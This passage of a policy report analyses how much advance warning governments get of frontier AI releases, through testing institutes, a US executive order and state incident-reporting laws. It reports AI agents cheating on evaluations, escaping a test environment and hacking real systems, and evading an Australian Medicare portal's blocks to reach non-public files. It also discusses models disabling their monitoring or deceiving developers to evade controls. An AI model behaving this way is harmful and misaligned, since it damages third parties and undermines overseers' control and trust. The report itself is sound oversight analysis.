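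The number of attempts matters too. The 45 per cent counts a challenge as solved if o1 managed it at least once in ten tries, and o1's average success rate on a single try was 35 per cent. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, testers who make n attempts see at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model solves a task one time in ten, its chance of solving it at least once is 10 per cent with a single attempt, 27 per cent with three, 65 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with thirty. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so testers who have time for only three attempts will usually miss an ability that an attacker could use.

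When tasks are long, there may not be time to run even three attempts one after another. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, to test whether a model could take administrative control of the company's research systems on its own. In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is presumably the time of its fastest run.

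Testing around the clock, three days is enough for one 42.6-hour run and part of a second, and two weeks is enough for seven consecutive runs. Testers can run many copies at once, and the cost of $429 per solve for GPT-6 Astra would be unlikely to stop them. But parallel runs don't help with the kind of work the institutes did on o1, because staff had to read one round of results before they could fix the faults for the next. If testing ends before slow runs finish, testers have to leave those runs out or count them as failures.

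Haste can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, which made the start easier than AISI intended. AISI has also found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, and a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. To catch either problem, testers have to examine what the model did, but it is tempting to look only at the score when time is short.

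AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or human help could improve them. That seems right about the models' skill, but it doesn't follow that they could break into any real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is unusual today.

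### Standing relationships and automated tests

A few days may still be enough for testers who have done most of the work beforehand. An institute with a standing agreement can settle access terms early and keep a set of tests ready to run. AISI made its testing software, Inspect, open source in 2024 and invited companies, academics and other governments to use it. It has since added a tool that stops testing where estimates are already precise and continues where they are uncertain, and another that helps staff follow what an agent did during a long run.

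With two weeks' notice and the base case's figures, officials reach a decision nine days after release. Suppose that a standing agreement removes the 5 access days and ready-made tests cut the 14 days of testing to 5. Then

U = 14 − (0 + 5 + 4) = 5 days.

So the reply has force. A well-prepared institute could do more with two weeks than an unprepared one with three.

The saving is largest for abilities that testers already know how to measure. A more capable model may need a harder test. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. An early-access window of a few weeks is too short to build the next such test. AISI also saw the models do a kind of original security research that its earlier simulated networks had not elicited. Ready-made tests may measure the wrong thing when a model approaches a problem in a new way.

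Testers also need somewhere safe to run the model. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that its targets rely on. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had tightened the security of its evaluations and that work remained. Extra security measures delay an institute least if they are in place before the next model arrives.

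OpenAI has arranged something closer to permanent access for private assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data, and Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs. Testers who follow a model through its training can start learning about it well before the last few weeks. This gives a government advance notice only if the assessors may share their findings with it or its own institute obtains similar access.

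### CAISI's agreements and capacity

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the priorities of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. NIST mentions assessments both before and after release, so CAISI may have had early access fewer than 40 times. AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, but this total is hard to compare with CAISI's because it counts models rather than evaluations.

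CAISI has very few resources for work with five large developers. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The developers also don't space out their launches around CAISI's capacity. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An institute examining all three in the last weeks before launch would have had to examine them at the same time.

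The centre has also lost two directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, held the post for four days in April 2026. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still acting director. Congress has not given CAISI permanent legal standing.

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. On 24 November, the latest news item on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page was an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June. In late July, AISI had published a joint assessment with CAISI of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. CAISI may still be testing as much as before and telling American officials what it finds. But hospitals, banks and foreign governments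 can't prepare for results they never see, and outsiders can't judge how good the tests were.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute the findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Reporting directly to the White House could speed up decisions, but a faster decision would be of little use if officials had softened the findings. CAISI is also no longer the only American reviewer. It leads the unclassified evaluations, while the NSA leads the review under Executive Order 14409.

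### The dispute over US-first testing

AISI has a larger budget than its US counterpart, but the companies whose models it most needs to test are American. In the June 2026 Lords debate, a speaker recalled that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. AISI had tested both before release, but the episode showed how quickly the US government could cut off foreign access.

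On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations. According to ITPro, AISI did not get access, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access. Mint reported that he cited the test of GPT-6 Astra as evidence that AISI's "trusted relationships" still worked.

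Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to Mythos 5.1 to US and foreign partners, so it is unclear how far the company made its own choice. AISI had no right to the model in either case.

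The request concerned which country tested first and did not by itself bar Britain permanently. A senior American official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra may have followed an American one. The official cited the companies' nationality as a reason and did not mention doubts about AISI's security, although AISI's own incident would have given some grounds for them. The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". British networks are exposed to the same models, and the two institutes had tested o1 together in 2024.

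If one country tests after the other, the first can use up most of the second's time. Suppose a developer offers access 30 days before release, and American testers and officials take 23 days, as in the base case. That leaves AISI 7 days. Even with access arranged in advance, the British need 14 days for testing and 4 for a decision, so they decide 11 days after release. If both institutes start on day one, British officials can decide 12 days before release.

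The administration seems to have backed down in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had withdrawn the request, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without going against its wishes. Reuters relayed this in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), but got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespersons, OpenAI or Anthropic. Better evidence came the next day, when Narayan announced in a speech that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The evidence for the reversal therefore includes a British minister's public statement as well as a newspaper's sources, but no on-the-record statement from Washington.

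Narayan's statement would allow an American review to come first, as long as AISI gets the model before launch, and it doesn't specify how many days before. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled suggests that OpenAI, at least, was still cooperating. A better test of the October reversal would be whether Anthropic gives AISI its next Mythos model, and how long before launch.

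## The 30-day early-access window in the United States

Executive Order 14409 had already set up voluntary early access of up to 30 days for testing new models when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test them before AISI did. An earlier federal scheme was compulsory, but it gave officials reports rather than access to models.

### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models. That 1950 law gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained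 mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

The general threshold was ten times the EU's, so officials would have heard about fewer models, but they would have received more information about each one than the EU's short notification requires.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the duty into quarterly reports covering current runs and those planned for the next six months. A company that decided on a new run and started it just after a quarter began might not have had to report it for three and a half months. In the worked example for the EU, the launch came 205 days after training started, so officials would still have had about 100 days' notice. The department never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty lapsed with it. For the next sixteen months, federal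 officials depended mainly on what companies chose to tell them, partly through the agreements with CAISI.

### How section 3 works

The new order was largely a response to Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it would extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up an early-access scheme for such models, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

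The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can attack computer systems, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, the scheme would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Because the measurements are classified, a developer can't determine alone whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with significant cyber capabilities to expect to have to ask. The order allows them to ask while a model is still under development. Asking early could matter more for advance notice than the 30-day limit, which applies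 to access but not to conversations. A developer that asks in March about a model it plans to release in July has given officials four months' notice, even if they can't use the model until June.

The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. Developers give access to *covered* models, which suggests that the decision comes first, but the NSA could hardly measure a model's abilities without using it, unless it relied on the developer's results. If officials spent the first ten of their 30 days on this decision, they would have 20 left for everything else.

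Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted uses. Negotiating the details can add to the access days (A). The window closes when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a term the order does not define. The word "other" implies that the government counts as a trusted partner. It is less clear whether an outside firm that tests the model for the developer also counts. If it does, the window would have to close before that firm could start work.

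Developers and officials choose the partners together, but Mondaq points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing them. Officials therefore influence which companies get a valuable product before their competitors, and outsiders cannot check how they use that influence.

Section 3 ends with the clause that disclaims mandatory licensing. Under a clause at the end of the Federal Register text that has had less attention, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials asked for 45 days, a developer could refuse because the scheme is voluntary, but it could not use the order to sue them for exceeding 30 days.

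### From 90 days to 30

A May draft would have given officials access for up to 90 days. Companies reportedly pressed for 14 days. Trump halted a first planned signing, as CBS News recalled in September, and the order he eventually signed set the figure at 30 days. Mondaq describes this as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the 30-day figure.

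David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, argued for the shorter period in a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now go through the government's review while preparing a release, without delaying it. He added that, according to lawyers who draft executive orders, 30 days meant calendar days. Thirty business days would have given officials six weeks, which is 12 days longer.

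Sacks is right that government testing can overlap with the developer's own testing and safeguard work in the weeks before a launch. But if the government testers find a serious problem on day 25, the developer must either postpone the release or go ahead despite it. The promise that the review won't delay releases can be kept only if the review finds nothing that takes long to fix.

The argument for a longer window is that officials would have more time to act after the tests. On the base-case figures, they would have 67 days left with 90 days' access but only 7 with 30, and with 14 they would not finish the tests in time. But the draft's 90 days, like the 30, were only a maximum, so the dispute over the number matters somewhat less than it seems to. The number still sets an expectation, and a company that offers three days when officials expect 30 will have to explain why.

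Sacks also wrote that the scheme applies only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to incremental versions of existing models. If officials compare each version with the one before it, five small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them counting as a step change. A fixed level of capability would avoid this problem, and the order's reference to a threshold suggests a fixed level. Outsiders can't tell which approach the government uses without seeing the framework that the agencies later wrote.

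### The secret framework

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents.

Reports conflict over which companies had seen the framework by then. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A day later, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans as saying that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final version. Smaller developers seem to have had less access. *A secret AI review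 framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Developers who were left out have to decide whether to join the scheme without knowing what joining involves.

Accounts of the official reasons for secrecy have also changed. Constantin reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. By the end of October, the government was withholding the framework partly on national security grounds. Either the earlier report was wrong or officials classified the document later.

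Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece, partly defends the scheme. It grants that secret approval methods would be unacceptable for medicines or cars, but argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. This could help both cyber defence and offence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues instead that governments evaluate models so that the public can trust them, and that nobody can trust a review whose criteria and reviewers are secret. People may suspect favouritism if officials clear a model, or a political grudge if they object to one. The article accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but wants the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria published.

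Most of the framework could probably be published without giving up the head start. Attackers would learn nothing useful from knowing what event starts the 30 days, how long the NSA has to decide, or what happens when tests overrun, but these details would be useful to hospitals and banks that hope to receive early warnings. Publishing the benchmark is riskier, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. Only the text could answer Conner's question about whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and an answer would have helped AISI in September.

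### What the government has released since

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. It sued on 1 September, and the government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussion.

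Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of document, including the framework itself and the records that identify trusted partners. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement with the group. The fullest account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the refusal letter and its index by Bot Mutiny, a small site. The government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages and wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential deliberations.

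The index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". It also lists a draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, that includes discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. That discussion was therefore still going on nine days before Trump signed the order.

The other 28 records are emails and one letter in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules. The latest is dated 17 September. According to the government, the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received. Using these lists would make it quick to find organisations able to use the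 model. But the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better defensive tools, and some of those may not be customers of any frontier developer.

The letter of 30 October is the latest firm evidence that the framework remained secret. The White House did publish the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Those measures could make models safer, but they don't give the government advance notice of releases. On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set deadlines, including the end of the year for hiring an external auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*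 (2026), which reports the meeting, does not mention the August framework.

A court could still order the government to release the text. Congress might also obtain it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies and of ties between the White House and industry. The chairs could start issuing subpoenas in January, although a subpoena might not make the text public.

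### Whether open-weight models are covered

Several accounts suggest that the framework leaves out open-weight models, but none of them quotes an official text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, describes a review of certain models "that don't release their code to the public". That wording is imprecise, because a developer can publish a model's weights without its training code, and Protect Democracy was suing because it hadn't seen the framework. Semafor cites a Politico report that the review would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper software. That would exclude Chinese open-weight models because they are foreign, but it would not exclude a leading American one. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should apply to open-weight models, which suggests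 that it doesn't clearly do so already.

If anything, the order favors including open-weight models. It defines a covered model by cyber capability alone, and its clause against licensing mentions the "publication" of models alongside their release and distribution. The agencies could therefore have included open-weight models, and if they left them out, that was their own choice. The reports seem more likely to mean that open-weight models are exempt, but this is unconfirmed.

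Even if the framework covers open-weight releases, the 30-day window fits them badly. Under the order, the 30 days run back from the day other trusted partners get the model, but a developer that publishes its weights to everyone at once has no separate date for trusted partners.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented model to have gone through the review, but some important dates are still missing. People outside the company knew about Astra early because OpenAI published the model's solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems on 1 August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little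 or no human help.

A White House official said that OpenAI had already "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI*. It is less certain whether officials had the model itself by then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI *would* ask government agencies to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deploying it.

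On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported the same day that a broad release was coming soon but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. The rollout began on 3 September. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him saying the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", though he gave no dates for it.

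| Interval | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics results (1 August) to rollout (3 September) | 33 | Documented |
| Warning (7 August) to rollout | 27 | Documented |
| Warning to Critical classification (1 September) | 25 | Documented |
| Critical classification to rollout | 2 | Documented |
| Start of government access to rollout | 27 at most | Inferred, if access began after the warning |
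| Start of government access to first partner's access | Unknown | No published dates |

The figure of 27 days for government access depends on a fairly natural reading of OpenAI's plans that could be wrong. The company may have meant a further round of tests, and CAISI could have had an earlier version under its own agreement. Officials could also have had less time if they received the model well after 7 August. The documented 27 days between the warning and the rollout show how long officials knew about the danger, but not how long the review lasted.

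If officials did get access on 7 August and worked at the base-case pace, they would have reached a decision after 23 days, four days before the rollout. But the order's window closes when the first trusted partner gets the model, and nobody has published that date for Astra. If a partner received it a week before the rollout, officials had at most 20 days and would have decided three days too late.

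It is also unclear what the review achieved. OpenAI itself classified Astra as Critical, and the government has not announced whether the NSA designated it a covered model. OpenAI limited access to the strongest cyber capabilities, but it may have planned to do so even without the review. The day after the rollout, Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had warned of the model's abilities and released it anyway.

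Officials may have had much of their time with Astra because OpenAI was already delaying the release for its own reasons. The company had paused work that did not meet its new security requirements and was strengthening its safeguards during August, so the government could review the model at the same time with little further delay. A developer with its safeguards already in place would lose more by waiting, and the order does not require it to wait.

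## Incident-reporting deadlines and the warning they give

OpenAI took part in the federal review of GPT-6 Astra voluntarily, but California law already requires developers to report certain serious incidents involving frontier models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but being shorter than a 30-day early-access window doesn't make them stricter. The 30 days end at a release, while an incident deadline starts after something has gone wrong, and often only once the developer has discovered it.

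An incident report therefore gives advance notice only if the developer has not yet released the model when the report arrives. Suppose the incident happens n days before the release, and the developer takes f days to find it and r days to report it. The lead time is then

L = n − (f + r).

An incident-reporting deadline limits only the time between a developer noticing an incident and reporting it. Suppose a model misbehaves 60 days before its release, and the developer reports this on the last day allowed. If the developer notices after 10 days, officials get 35 days' warning under a 15-day deadline and 47 under a three-day deadline. If the developer takes 58 days to notice, the report arrives 13 days after the release under the 15-day deadline and one day after it under the three-day deadline.

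### Incidents with unreleased models

Models can cause incidents well before anyone outside the company can use them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a testing environment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Officials can learn from a report about such a model what it did to a real system, which they can't learn from a compute figure.

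Officials can't rely on incidents for warning, however. A model that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands may cause no trouble inside the company, leaving nothing to report. The state laws also require only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A report of internal use could alert officials to an unreleased model, though companies also use their released models internally. Developers don't have to give test results or a planned release date.

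### What counts as an incident

The three states use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York adopted it in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text of the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. An incident qualifies if

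- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

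A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

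Only the deception provision can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so it is the most likely source of advance notice. It is also narrow, covering a model that deceives its developer but possibly not one that openly breaks into another organisation's computers.

A thief who copies an unreleased model's weights can run the model or publish the weights, and publishing them would amount to an unplanned open-weight release. Yet under the state definition, the developer has to report the theft only once someone has died or been injured, unless another provision applies.

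The reporting duty may also not cover a model still in training. The laws define a frontier model as one that a developer *trained* with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this excludes a model that misbehaves at 8×10^25 operations, even if the developer intends to train it well past the threshold.

### Deadlines and recipients

The EU Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to file an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day limit covers the theft of a model's weights, even if no one has been hurt.

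| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
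| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million (May 2026 amendment) | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, treats New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

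The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose an engineer sees logs on a Monday suggesting that a model has disabled its monitoring, and the company confirms this three weeks later. If the logs support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the report is due in Illinois on Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, so the report would be due 36 days after the engineer saw the logs. New York's wording is less clear than Illinois's. It sets the deadline at 72 hours from a determination "or" from learning the relevant facts, and a company might claim that it can choose the later date.

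All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports could save lives, but they will rarely give notice of a coming release.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including their affiliates' revenue, face penalties for failing to do so. For the smallest company in that group, California's maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The Illinois figures match New York's and come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May.

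State officials don't have to share the reports they receive with other governments. California's and Illinois's may pass them to the federal government, and New York's may pass them to other government bodies. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

### Reports that don't depend on an incident

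Two other duties in the state laws come closer to advance notice. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

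As with the EU's Model Report, the guaranteed lead time is zero. But the laws define deployment broadly enough that the report might precede the public launch. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a hospital a model to find security flaws in its own network seems to count as deployment. If such trusted partners get the model 14 days before everyone else, the report is due 14 days before the public launch. Officials would still have no guaranteed notice before the partners get the model, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the report.

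Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, every three months by default. Under California's law, a developer can specify another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must approve any change.

The longer a company uses a model internally before releasing it, the more likely a quarterly summary is to arrive before the release. Suppose internal use lasts w days, where w is less than the 91 days in a quarter, and its start is unrelated to the reporting calendar. The chance that a reporting date falls during internal use is w/91, and if one does, it falls on average w/2 days before the release.

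| Internal use before release | Chance of a reporting date before release | Average lead time if so |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 15 days |
| 60 days | 66% | 30 days |
| 80 days | 88% | 40 days |

These are upper limits on what officials can expect, because the company may not have finished an assessment by the reporting date, and the laws don't require the summary to name the model or its release date. The laws do help with models used only inside the company, which a launch-day report would miss if they never launch. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more disclosure at this stage and has proposed that companies tell Washington how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

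New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts but not its coming models, so it gives officials no notice of a particular release. New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, and could perhaps ask for planned release dates without a new statute. None of the three laws lets officials delay a release, though separate bills address such delays.

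Officials could get a warning from employees earlier than from any of these documents. California protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to wait for an incident or a launch.

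### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* relays Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account. OpenAI's researchers had used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. When the site blocked it, the agent found a way around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI and the Australian government both reported no evidence that it had reached patient records.

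OpenAI learned of this in August, during a review it had started partly because of the Hugging Face hack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and reporting by the Guardian, puts the discovery in mid-August. The date used in the table, 15 August, is an assumption.

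| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 15 August (assumed) | OpenAI discovers the access | 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence | 89 |
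| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Albanese announces the breach in New York | 97 |

The five-paragraph email went to a public inbox. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI explained in it that the model had run commands on the server through the public part of the site, without logging in. Such details help someone repair a server, but for 84 days the agency had not known about a weakness that a human attacker could presumably have used too.

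OpenAI spent 26 of those days investigating after it discovered the access. It wanted to send a detailed account after the investigation, but later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The state laws address this problem by letting a developer file a first report and amend it later.

The Australian government then added delays of its own. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. Albanese's office heard of the breach on the weekend before his announcement. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. With a shorter deadline, the email would have come sooner, but the agency might still have taken 12 days to reply.

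### What a deadline would have changed

Suppose Australia had required OpenAI to report the access within 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days of discovering it, and OpenAI had used all the time allowed.

| Rule | Discovery | Latest notice | Days after access | Days earlier than the actual email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 15 August | 16 August | 59 | 25 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 18 August | 61 | 23 |
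| 15 days | 15 August | 30 August | 73 | 11 |
| 15 days, with discovery after a week | 25 June | 10 July | 22 | 62 |

Any of the three deadlines would have led to earlier notice, the strictest by more than three weeks. But even a report on the day of discovery would have come 58 days after the access, so slow detection accounts for about 69 per cent of the 84 days. If OpenAI discovered the access on 10 or 20 August, detection took 53 or 63 days, which is still most of the 84 days. Had OpenAI discovered it within a week, Australia would have learned of it 37 days sooner under a 15-day deadline than under a 24-hour deadline with discovery after 58 days.

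A deadline that starts on discovery also gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents. OpenAI might have found the access much later, or never, if the Hugging Face hack had not prompted a review. New York's and Illinois's "reasonable belief" standard covers a company that has seen the evidence and puts off drawing a conclusion, but probably not one that has never read its logs. To get incidents detected sooner, a government would have to require companies to monitor agents that can reach the internet, or to review the agents' logs within a fixed number of days.

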